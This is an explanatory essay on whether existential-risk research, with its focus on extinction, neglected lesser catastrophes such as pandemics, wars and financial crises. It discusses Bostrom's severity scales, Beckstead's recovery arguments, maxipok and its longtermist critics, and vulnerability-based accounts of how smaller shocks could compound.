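# Whether a focus on extinction led existential-risk research to overlook lesser disasters

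## The severity scale and what critics claim

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Its usual subjects include nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a handful of institutes formed around it, among them the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The field is small but has money and some influence. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp put the philanthropic funding of its institutions at hundreds of millions of dollars and say its ideas appear in reports from the UN Secretary-General.

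Critics say that existential-risk researchers focused so much on extinction that they overlooked smaller and more likely disasters, such as a pandemic that kills millions, a major war or a breakdown of institutions. Humanity would survive any of these, but it might be more vulnerable to something worse afterward. Defenders answer that such disasters were never the field's responsibility. The dispute is partly about terminology, because researchers used two different thresholds of severity and did not always make clear which one they meant.

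### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a harm reaches, and intensity, meaning how badly it affects each of them. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of coping with its aftermath. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live as they would wish. A lifetime prison sentence, for example, is terminal for one person. These categories form a diagram with six cells. Bostrom's examples fill five of them, and the sixth, for harms that are global and terminal, is existential risk. He treated probability as a separate dimension and left it off the diagram.

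| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Besides extinction, this covers a collapse from which survivors never rebuild a technological society, and a repressive world government that nobody could ever overthrow. On Bostrom's account, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be a global but endurable harm, however cruel, because an existential loss must be permanent.

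Bostrom put moderate global warming, major worldwide recessions and a world war fought with conventional weapons in that class of global, endurable harms. He also judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, although it might be terminal for the cities hit. He added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable or minor. But in the same paper he described the worst catastrophes people had lived through, including the two world wars and the great epidemics, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He reasoned that they had not much changed the total of human happiness and suffering or settled the long-term fate of the species. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, returned to the point with a graph of world population on which the Spanish flu,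 the world wars and the Holocaust barely show.

Passages like these drew the sharpest criticism. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, complain that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that slavery, genocide, world wars and pandemics, including COVID-19, all fall below it. They add that an event could qualify only once nobody was left to verify it. Here they overlook that the definition also covers outcomes with survivors, and they confuse a risk with its realisation. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people feared then that the blast might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not. Their stronger point is that no event in recorded human history has been both global and terminal. Researchers who want to learn from past disasters therefore have to study ones that Bostrom did not class as existential.

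Another difficulty is that calling a disaster "endurable" means predicting that humanity will recover from it, and it may take decades or centuries to find out whether that prediction is right. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, avoided the field's standard terms partly because the right label for an event depends on long-run effects that are very hard to foresee. He pointed out that, under Bostrom's formal definition, a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would count as existential or not depending on whether civilisation recovered its course.

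### Global catastrophic risk

Six years after Bostrom's paper, a book he co-edited, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), set a much lower threshold for severity. It used the title phrase loosely, for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This definition applies whether or not humanity could recover. The editors' examples ranged from volcanic eruptions and pandemics to worldwide tyranny and economic collapse.

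The editors gave two pairs of figures to show roughly where the line fell. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped it. The editors deliberately left the threshold vague within this thousandfold gap. Strictly, 10 million deaths is a clear case rather than a minimum, though Baum took it as the approximate minimum in a review of the book.

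By this measure global catastrophes are fairly common. The editors' partial list of events with more than 10 million deaths includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the Spanish flu and both world wars. They redrew Bostrom's grid to include such events, adding an "imperceptible" level of intensity and a "trans-generational" scope for harms that reach all future generations. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells where scope is at least global and intensity at least endurable. Existential risks are in the worst of these cells, and the Spanish flu is in the mildest. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objected that the labels overlap, because the editors' "terminal" includes drastic and permanent losses that people would live through. The objection is fair, and it shows that survival alone does not determine whether an event is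 existential.

A mid-severity disruption, or lesser shock, harms many countries or kills millions, but civilisation would be expected to recover from it. Many such shocks, such as a conventional world war, count as global catastrophic risks but not as existential risks. Others, such as a war that killed a million people across several countries, fall in the gap that Bostrom and Cirkovic left open. Critics who say that the field excluded lesser shocks by definition are therefore right about the 2002 definition and mostly wrong about the 2008 one. Schuster and Woods concede that most scholars in the field came to prefer the broader category of global catastrophic risk.

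Researchers have not used the broader category consistently, however. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, first published in 2018, describes scenarios that could in severe cases kill a significant portion of the human population. Beckstead, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set his lower tier at hundreds of millions of deaths. He cites estimates that the Second World War killed between 40 and 85 million people, or 2 to 4 per cent of humanity, which is below his tier but several times the 2008 figure. Someone who worked on "global catastrophic risk" in Beckstead's sense could therefore have done very little work on disasters that kill around 10 million people.

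Beckstead also described a split within the field. One school wanted to concentrate almost entirely on events that could cause extinction, because it believed humanity would recover from anything less. He associated it with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI) and many effective altruists interested in the far future. The other school, which included him and Open Philanthropy, gave weight to both extinction and lesser catastrophes. Beckstead was a participant in this debate, and his division is rough, since the Future of Humanity Institute had also produced the 2008 book, whose editors chose not to limit it to existential risk. Still, his account shows that the field had no single policy on lesser disasters.

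### Four shocks and four claims

The shocks critics usually have in mind are the global financial crisis of 2008, the populist upheavals of the following decade, COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Writers tend to cite them separately, often without existential-risk research in mind. PreventionWeb's *Critical responses to global systemic risk in an era of polycrisis* cites the financial crisis, the pandemic and recent conflicts to show how closely economic, social and environmental systems are now connected. In Global Geneva's *Global preparedness addressing long term risks*, the Australian MP Andrew Leigh argues that populist politics "makes catastrophe more likely" because it focuses attention on the short term.

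These four differ widely in severity. COVID-19 resembles the influenza pandemic that Bostrom and Cirkovic chose as their clear case of a global catastrophe. A financial crisis could qualify as one mainly through its economic cost, and Bostrom had already classed major recessions as endurable harms. The war in Ukraine has killed far more than 10,000 people and far fewer than 10 million, which leaves it in the undefined gap. Populist upheaval has no obvious death toll, so if it belongs in the discussion, it is because of its effect on other dangers.

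Critics who say the field was blind to lesser disasters may be making as many as four separate claims, about attention, foresight, consequence and cause. Each claim needs different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

The attention claim is that researchers studied lesser shocks too little. Publication and grant records would support it if they contained little on pandemics, wars or failing institutions except as routes to extinction, and would weaken it if they showed that the field's own members had done a good deal of work on these subjects in their own right. Judging what is too little also requires a baseline. Bostrom liked to point out that scholars had written more about dung beetles than about human extinction. Schuster and Woods ran a similar database search in March 2020 and found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on "dung beetles" and 7,166 on "genocide".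 They took the last number as evidence of a large literature that existential-risk scholars ignored. The count is equally consistent with the view that a small field should leave genocide to the many people already studying it.

The foresight claim is that researchers misjudged how likely lesser shocks were. Dated forecasts would support it if they put such shocks well below the rate at which they later occurred, and would count against it if they were about right or too high. One surprise is weak evidence, since an event to which a good forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should still happen one time in ten. Researchers could also neglect a danger without thinking it improbable. Beckstead wrote that for almost every kind of risk he knew of, with advanced AI as a possible exception, a catastrophe short of extinction was much more likely than extinction, and he understood most advocates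 of an extinction-only focus to agree. If he understood them correctly, they neglected those catastrophes for some reason other than low probability. But he was writing about hundreds of millions of deaths, so his remark is not evidence of what anyone expected of financial crises or populist movements.

The consequence claim is that leaving out lesser shocks made researchers' estimates of existential risk wrong. It is the most serious claim for the field on its own terms, because the field exists to reduce that risk. To support it, critics must show that such shocks add materially to the chance of an existential catastrophe by routes the estimates omitted. The claim would fail if the addition were negligible or if the estimates already included it. Liu, Lauta and Maas take the critics' side in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, arguing that existential outcomes may come from interacting processes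 that would not individually seem worth attention even as global catastrophic risks. The war in Ukraine is a simple example. According to a foresight report from the Government of Canada (2023), an accidental slide into large-scale nuclear war seemed likelier after the invasion than at any time since the fall of the Soviet Union. If that judgement is correct, a war far below existential scale raised the odds of one that might reach it.

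An interest in extinction does not by itself exclude smaller catastrophes from the analysis. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages: a harm begins, it grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and it reaches everyone. Their scheme includes disasters that stop at the second stage, although including them is not the same as examining how they affect humanity's defences against the next disaster. Bostrom reported in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. A single percentage may or may not include these indirect effects, and it is hard to check which.

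The causal claim is that the focus on extinction, rather than something else, explains whatever the field left out. Beckstead's two schools suggest a test. The claim would look stronger if researchers who focused only on extinction neglected lesser shocks more than colleagues with similar resources and a broader focus, but weaker if people with no special interest in extinction neglected them just as much. Rival explanations also have to be ruled out. On nuclear war, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that he had nothing to add to the vast existing literature on strategy and politics, which is a division of labour more than a judgement about severity. In the same paper he recommended disease surveillance, drug stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals, arguing that measures against limited epidemics would also reduce the risk of an existential one, so a focus on extinction can sometimes lead to work on smaller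 disasters. Schuster and Woods blame a technocratic outlook and a colonialist attitude towards past suffering as well as Bostrom's narrow terms, and either of those attitudes could have persisted under broader definitions.

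## Why the field put extinction first, and the reply that lesser shocks were not its task

Existential-risk researchers had two main reasons for concentrating on extinction. They believed it would be far worse than any other disaster, because it would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. They also believed that hardly anyone else was studying it, whereas governments, insurers and academic disciplines already worked on more likely shocks. Defenders of the field can draw on both reasons to argue that lesser shocks were never its task. This argument, the mandate reply, needs more support than either reason provides.

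### From future lives to maxipok

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead listed four ethical questions on which the argument from future lives depends. He answered that it is important that people exist in the future, that each extra period of flourishing adds no less value than the last, that benefits do not count for less because they come later, and that it is right to maximise expected value (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) even in a one-off gamble with long odds and high stakes. He said these answers strongly suggest that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. Someone who sees no loss in people never coming into existence would instead count extinction today as about 8 billion deaths and add nothing for the future.

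The next premise is that the future could hold an enormous number of people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), first circulated in 2000, gives a deliberately crude estimate. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, assumed that about 10 billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that humanity lasts for the billion or so years the Earth has left. That comes to 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once. He left out settlement of other planets, which would raise the figure a great deal.

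Kent asked what risk of destroying the Earth would be acceptable in a physics experiment. Some people had speculated that a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea. One group also used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance was below 2 in 100 million, and called that bound safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. As he read it, British policy on radioactive waste accepted at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting future lives makes the limit ten million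 times stricter, at 1 in 10²², though Kent conceded that this last step was "controversial in all sorts of ways".

The number of possible future lives is not enough to single out extinction, because a lesser disaster might also spoil the future. The case for putting extinction first therefore also depends on humanity recovering from lesser disasters. Kent asked whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed fit for life. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so he took a "yes" to mean that a person highly values future lives. But anyone who answers "yes" also assumes that the few survivors would have descendants and rebuild. The extinction-only school that Beckstead described made the same assumption.

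Finally, the argument holds only if people today can reduce existential risk and have no other way to improve the distant future by as much. Bostrom concluded in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later recast this conclusion as maxipok, a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially. Under this rule, they would maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

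Karnofsky (2014), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this inference flawed in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*. He agreed that most of the good people do may come from their effects on later generations. But he gave only limited weight to an argument built on speculative predictions about space settlement, and he thought that people who pursued tangible, fairly certain benefits had done more for the long run than people who aimed at it directly. He also reported a defence of Bostrom he had heard in conversation, that Bostrom's definition is not limited to extinction and so presumably includes lasting economic and technological stagnation. Karnofsky observed that "minimise existential risk" could then include almost any contribution to general human empowerment.

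If that is right, maxipok does not imply that lesser shocks should be ignored. Under maxipok, a recession or an epidemic would matter if it made an existential catastrophe more likely. It is the premise about recovery that excludes lesser shocks, and that premise is a prediction about how societies behave after disasters. An ethical argument about future people has no bearing on that prediction.

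### The argument from neglect

A person who cares only about people alive now could still want more work on the least likely and most severe outcomes, if too few people study them. Health ministries plan for influenza, insurers price storms and floods, and economists have long studied financial crises. One more researcher would add little to these subjects but might be among the first to look closely at a neglected one.

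Kent thought that nobody in the collider debate had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. A second group of physicists first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and dropped the phrase after he criticised it. He saw the same neglect in environmental policy. Many people appreciated the serious costs of global warming, he wrote, but few had considered the small chance of a truly catastrophic change in climate, which might be the larger cost. He asked for research into unlikely catastrophes "rather than focusing only on likelier outcomes", so he was not proposing to drop the study of likelier ones.

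The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener tried to explain why such neglect arises. In a tragedy of the commons, each person has an incentive to use up a shared resource. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Cambridge centre's summary of a public lecture by Wiener, points out that societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience, but very rare catastrophes give them little or no experience to learn from. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, names three causes. People underrate dangers they cannot call to mind, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and the law deters weakly because a big enough disaster could leave nobody to sue or nobody able to pay. He adds that ordinary people tend to worry more than experts about vivid, familiar dangers, but experts worry more about these rare ones.

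Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that catastrophes are rare and that their sizes tend to follow fat-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases far exceed the rest. Insurers and regulators who base premiums or safety rules on past losses are therefore also likely to leave out the worst catastrophes.

This is a good case for having some specialists in rare catastrophes. Wiener's explanation also suggests why the field might exclude recessions, epidemics and conventional wars, since the world has had plenty of practice with them. But he also warned that precautions against one rare catastrophe can increase the risk of another, so careless priorities could themselves be dangerous. A specialist who looked at each hazard separately could easily miss such effects.

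### A worked example

In an invented example, a lesser shock has a 50 per cent chance of happening this century and would kill 20 million people. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction even if the shock never comes, and 8 billion people are alive. The figure for future lives is 100 trillion, a thousandth of Kent's, as if humanity had one chance in a thousand of lasting as long as he imagined and would otherwise end soon.

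| Invented figures | Lesser shock | Extinction without the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 50% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million | 8 billion |
| Expected present deaths | 10 million | 8 million |
| Expected loss of future lives, if the shock does not affect extinction risk | None | 100 billion |
| Expected loss of future lives, if the shock raises extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points | 100 billion | 100 billion |

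The shock is slightly worse if we count only present deaths, but extinction is about 10,000 times worse if we also count future lives. Now suppose that the shock, if it occurs, raises the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points because it weakens governments or sets rivals against each other. Since the shock has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall risk of extinction. That is as much as all the other causes combined, so preventing the shock would be worth as much as removing them.

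The number of future lives does not affect this result. The two dangers matter equally when the chance of the shock, multiplied by the extra extinction risk it brings, equals the extinction risk from everything else. The number of future lives multiplies both sides of that equation, so it cancels out. Raising it from 100 trillion to 100 quadrillion would make both dangers a thousand times worse.

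Even a much smaller effect, such as a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the risk of extinction, would mean the loss of 10 billion expected future lives, a thousand times the shock's expected death toll. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it could have the opposite sign. If the shock frightened governments into preparing for worse, it might lower the risk of extinction, and by the same arithmetic a disaster that killed 20 million people would count as a benefit overall.

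The argument from future lives therefore ranks outcomes, with extinction as the worst, but it does not show which causes of those outcomes researchers may ignore. It also does not settle where to spend money, because that depends on how much a given effort would reduce each risk. Kent made a similar point about what he called the argument of dominant risk, which holds that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than existing ones. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for saying that the deaths were lost in the noise of natural mortality.

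### The strong form: lesser shocks are irrelevant

The reply that lesser shocks were not the field's task has a strong form, in which they are irrelevant to preventing existential catastrophe, and a weak form, in which they are relevant but other people are better placed to deal with them. Both are reconstructions, because no prominent defender of the field seems to have stated either outright.

The extinction-only school comes closest to the strong form. To illustrate its thinking, Beckstead quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that enough people would survive a nuclear war, a supervirus or a supervolcano to preserve the species, whereas hostile machine superintelligences could seek out the survivors. Muehlhauser was explaining why AI might be the most urgent existential risk, so he needed to show only that the species would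 survive the other disasters. For lesser disasters to be irrelevant, the survivors would also have to recover fully and be no more vulnerable to another catastrophe in the meantime.

Beckstead challenged this in 2015 while accepting, for the sake of argument, that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly. He separated "Level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "Level 2" events, which kill everyone. How much either kind threatens humanity's potential depends on the chance of the event multiplied by the chance that it does permanent damage. Extinction is certain to do permanent damage, but a Level 1 event is much more likely, and Beckstead thought there was some chance, highly uncertain and well below a half, that civilisation would never fully recover from one. He guessed that the two threats were in "the same rough ballpark" for everything except perhaps AI. He gave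 no figures, but as an illustration, if Level 1 events were 20 times as likely as extinction, a 5 per cent chance of permanent damage would make the two threats equal.

Beckstead doubted recovery mainly because nobody is sure what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, which has no parallel. The historian David Christian told him that industrialisation in some form was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr said that it required an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers. Past disasters do not settle the matter. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's population, on the estimates Beckstead cites, but it struck before rapid progress began, and the 1918 influenza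 and the two world wars each killed about 5 per cent or less.

Beckstead also suggested how the damage might happen. A catastrophe that hit the few regions strongest in science could stall research for decades, and a second disaster might strike in that time. The balance of power could shift towards authoritarian states, or wars between states could become common again while weapons kept improving. Less careful people might come to control dangerous technologies. He called some of these scenarios very speculative.

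Soeren Mindermann, one of several readers who replied to Beckstead, thought that societies might learn to coordinate better after a disaster caused by poor coordination, and that a setback could give institutions more time to mature before the most dangerous technologies arrived. Beckstead answered that people tend to apply a disaster's lessons only to the issue involved. The 1918 influenza helps people argue for biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress. Another reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that historians usually credit the Black Death with helping the peasants who survived it, as wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the modern world may work so differently that the case is weak evidence either way. That is reasonable, but it also limits what he himself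 can infer from history.

Other readers thought Beckstead had understated the danger. In an online discussion of his essay, Jim Terry asked why he had not considered that a Level 1 event might directly provoke a Level 2 event. A biological attack, for example, could lead another country to develop even worse weapons. Rust observed that crises tend to cluster. He noted that the First World War, though too small to count as a Level 1 event, killed many scientists, disrupted trade for decades, and arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War.

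Beckstead's argument refutes the strong form for catastrophes on the scale he had in mind, because nobody can be confident of recovery from an event with no precedent. It applies much less to the shocks that critics usually cite. He doubted recovery because Level 1 events would be far outside modern experience, and he conceded that the 1918 influenza and the world wars mostly did not seem to have endangered progress. COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis were smaller still by death toll. To show that such shocks threaten the long-term future, critics need an argument closer to Rust's, that one crisis can set off another.

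### Longtermist challenges to maxipok

The strong form is also weak because a shock could make the future worse without changing existential risk. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present actions, have recently made this point themselves. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism supports only a rather minimal version of it. William MacAskill, who co-wrote one of the best-known defences of longtermism, rejects maxipok outright in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written with Assadi.

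They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Suppose that an action changes the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe from p to p′, and changes the expected value of the future without such a catastrophe from v to v′. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the total effect is

(p′ − p)v + p′(v′ − v)

MacAskill and Assadi call (p′ − p)v the action's existential impact and p′(v′ − v) its trajectory impact. Maxipok is safe to follow only if the best actions overall always have close to the best existential impact.

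They test it with an imaginary case in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack from 1 per cent to zero. But it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If v is 1, the existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05. The net effect is a loss of 0.04, but under maxipok the world government is still the right choice.

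A defender of maxipok could answer that real futures are not like this. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call the view that futures divide this way Dichotomy, and they examine three reasons for believing it. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation will in time converge on something close to the best. They reply that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The second is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come near. They reply that suffering seems to have no matching limit, so bad futures could still vary enormously. The third is that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that anything less counts for almost nothing. They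 are agnostic about this, but they note that different groups may divide the resources of space and use them differently, which would put the total value somewhere in the middle.

Someone could also defend maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, because values, institutions or distributions of power may become effectively permanent. They think this is at least as likely as extinction this century, mainly because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and early claims to territory in space might be easy to defend. A dictator who secured power for 10 years might use that time to extend his rule by another 20, and then gain the technology to make it permanent.

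The paper judges the likelihood of lock-in without calculating it, and a sceptic could reasonably put it much lower. The paper also gives the field's critics only part of what they want. It recommends that altruists work on "grand challenges", where present decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, such as space governance and the rights of digital beings. Its list of events with possibly permanent effects includes whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic, which is close to the critics' concern about populism. A typical recession would probably fall short of the threshold unless it altered something that lasted. The shock in the invented example just reaches the threshold, and only because of its effect on extinction risk.

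### The weak form: others should handle lesser shocks

The weak form survives these objections because it admits that lesser shocks can affect the long-term future. The researcher Carl Shulman came closest to stating it in a comment on Beckstead's essay. He agreed that catastrophes short of extinction can do permanent harm, and that their total expected harm is often comparable to that of extinction. But he distinguished the total importance of a problem from the value of extra work on it. He wrote that most institutions gave extinction no additional priority in proportion to its long-run harm, and that some of the worst scenarios, such as nuclear winter, had almost no scientific literature. Work on the most extreme risks in particular might therefore offer neglected opportunities.

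Beckstead replied that advocates of an extinction-only focus had usually argued from importance, and that neglect did not clearly favour their side. He said that engineered pandemics received little attention whether they would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone, and that the same was true of the misuse of advanced AI and the loss of control over it. Nobody studied geomagnetic storms as a cause of extinction, but they posed essentially no such risk. Nuclear winter did get less attention than other nuclear questions, but preventing the worst case meant avoiding war between the United States and Russia, and governments already worked on that. He thought Shulman's point was most true of shelters that might help people survive an otherwise total catastrophe, but he had earlier concluded that extra effort on these had limited potential. Shulman called these "all good points" and agreed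 that neglect was only one factor.

The exchange concerned disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people. The weak form of the reply is more convincing for smaller disasters, because central banks, health agencies and defence ministries spend vastly more on recessions, influenza and conventional war than any existential-risk institute could. A few dozen philosophers and scientists would have added little to banking regulation, for example.

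Baum (2015), in *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity*, gives the weak form some indirect support. Many people are not motivated to help the far future, but Baum argues that they might still do a lot about catastrophic threats. Many protective measures have co-benefits, meaning advantages that do not depend on the catastrophe ever happening. Officials can also fit such measures into their existing goals and procedures, which Baum calls mainstreaming. He recommends starting with actions that have large co-benefits and are easy to mainstream. If benefits to people now alive justify so much of the work, others have their own reasons to do it, and specialists can turn to what remains. Baum says this includes actions that demand such large sacrifices that only people who accept the far-future argument will take them.

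But Baum's argument also makes the two tasks harder to separate. If the same measure protects people from both an ordinary disaster and extinction, a researcher who ignores the ordinary disaster will undervalue the measure. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* likewise argues that efforts against extinction often reduce the risk of recoverable catastrophes, which could still put technological and social progress on a worse course. Baum was also asking what would persuade people to act, and a measure can be easy to justify even if no one has worked out which disasters make extinction more likely.

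The weak form has most trouble with that last question. Epidemiologists have professional reasons to estimate how many people a pandemic would kill, and economists to estimate what it would cost, but neither group has much reason to ask whether, and by how much, it would raise the chance of nuclear war or weaken controls on dangerous research. In the invented example, existential-risk researchers could sensibly leave health agencies to prevent the shock, but not to estimate the 0.2 percentage points. Health agencies do not need that number to do their job, while existential-risk researchers need at least a rough idea of it to set their priorities.

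## Arguments that lesser shocks can add up to an existential catastrophe

In the invented example, the lesser shock mattered for the long-term future because it raised the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. To argue that real shocks do the same, critics of the field have to explain how a disaster that civilisation survives could leave civilisation more likely to fail later. Some writers have looked at the condition a society is in when disaster strikes. Others have described how many small failures could spread and combine.

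### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas came to the subject from law and disaster studies. In their 2018 paper *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, they adapted a formula from research on disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas thought that existential-risk researchers had mostly studied hazards, particularly single events that could end humanity directly and fairly quickly. A hazard is the event or agent that threatens harm, such as a pathogen or an asteroid. The harm also depends on vulnerability, which is a weakness in human systems that makes them more likely to fail when a hazard strikes, and on exposure, which is the extent to which the hazard can reach those systems. A major earthquake, for example, endangers people only if their buildings and institutions are in an earthquake zone and too weak to withstand it.

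A lesser shock can raise existential risk without making a later hazard more likely. Suppose that a hazard has a 1 per cent chance of occurring this century, a 50 per cent chance of then reaching the systems people rely on, and a 20 per cent chance of destroying them beyond repair if it does. Multiplying these invented figures gives an existential risk of 0.1 per cent. If a war or a financial crisis had already weakened those systems enough to raise the last figure to 40 per cent, the risk would double to 0.2 per cent.

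Liu, Lauta and Maas used the formula to sort causes rather than to calculate probabilities. They divided vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | Origin of the weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human nature or humanity's place in the universe | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | A failure to act | Governments had not deployed an asteroid defence, although the technology existed |
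| Active | Careless or badly designed action | The world relies on a few staple crops, so one engineered disease could ruin much of its food |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false |

The passive type corresponds to omission in law, and the active type to negligence. A state that is ready to launch on warning is an example of the intentional type, because it accepts a higher chance of accidental war in return for a more credible threat. Liu, Lauta and Maas cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

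Passive and active vulnerabilities can lie in infrastructure, institutions or culture. One cultural example is a deep distrust of government that undermines the response to a disaster. On this account, populist upheaval could add to existential risk by spreading such distrust.

The paper's boldest claim is that working only on direct hazards may make humanity more susceptible to the same outcome by indirect routes. If experts offer a simple technical remedy, such as more capacity to make vaccines, politicians may adopt it and feel excused from slower and costlier reforms. A protective measure can also create a weakness somewhere else. AI-enhanced surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime repress its citizens, and it could make nuclear deterrence less stable by revealing weapons that rivals had thought were hidden.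 In the invented figures, a policy that halved the hazard and doubled the vulnerability would leave the overall risk unchanged.

These cases are hypothetical, and the effect could be the opposite. For example, a vaccine programme might leave health agencies stronger and better trusted. Liu, Lauta and Maas claim only that the danger is possible, which is a reason to check a policy for side effects but not to expect that work on hazards generally backfires.

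They also conceded that the field was not "looking in the wrong places", because it had identified a core group of hazards that could end humanity on their own. For a few of these, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. If a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable, no society would be robust enough to survive. They also acknowledged that many of their examples already appeared in the field's literature. They argued that researchers had examined too few of the routes to an existential catastrophe, but they did not dispute Bostrom's definition of one.

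### Definitions and values

Cremer and Kemp objected to the definition. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), written when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they argued that the field's values influenced which dangers it studied. They called its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human, and total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being. Cremer and Kemp present this approach as an ideal type, so an individual researcher may hold only some of these beliefs.

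Under the techno-utopian approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches and keeps the highest feasible level of technology. Extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would both qualify. The approach gives comparatively little weight to a disaster that kills a great many people but does not stop humanity from reaching and keeping that level.

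Cremer and Kemp think this way of sorting outcomes also affects which hazards researchers focus on. To decide whether something is an existential risk, researchers try to imagine how it could kill everyone or destroy humanity's potential. They can tell a more complete story about a technology that does not yet exist than about climate change, where a large body of data limits what they can plausibly say. They therefore give speculative hazards higher priority. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that keeps searching for one all-destroying hazard "will end up writing science fiction".

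Cremer and Kemp also argue that researchers tend to assume people will inevitably build any powerful technology. Researchers who believe this have little reason to ask how humanity could reduce its exposure by not building a technology. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon.

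They would ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk. One of their examples is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. The spraying does not appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly. But if a war, a volcanic eruption or a solar flare stopped it for a long period, the planet could warm very quickly. An otherwise survivable shock could be much worse for a society that depended on the spraying.

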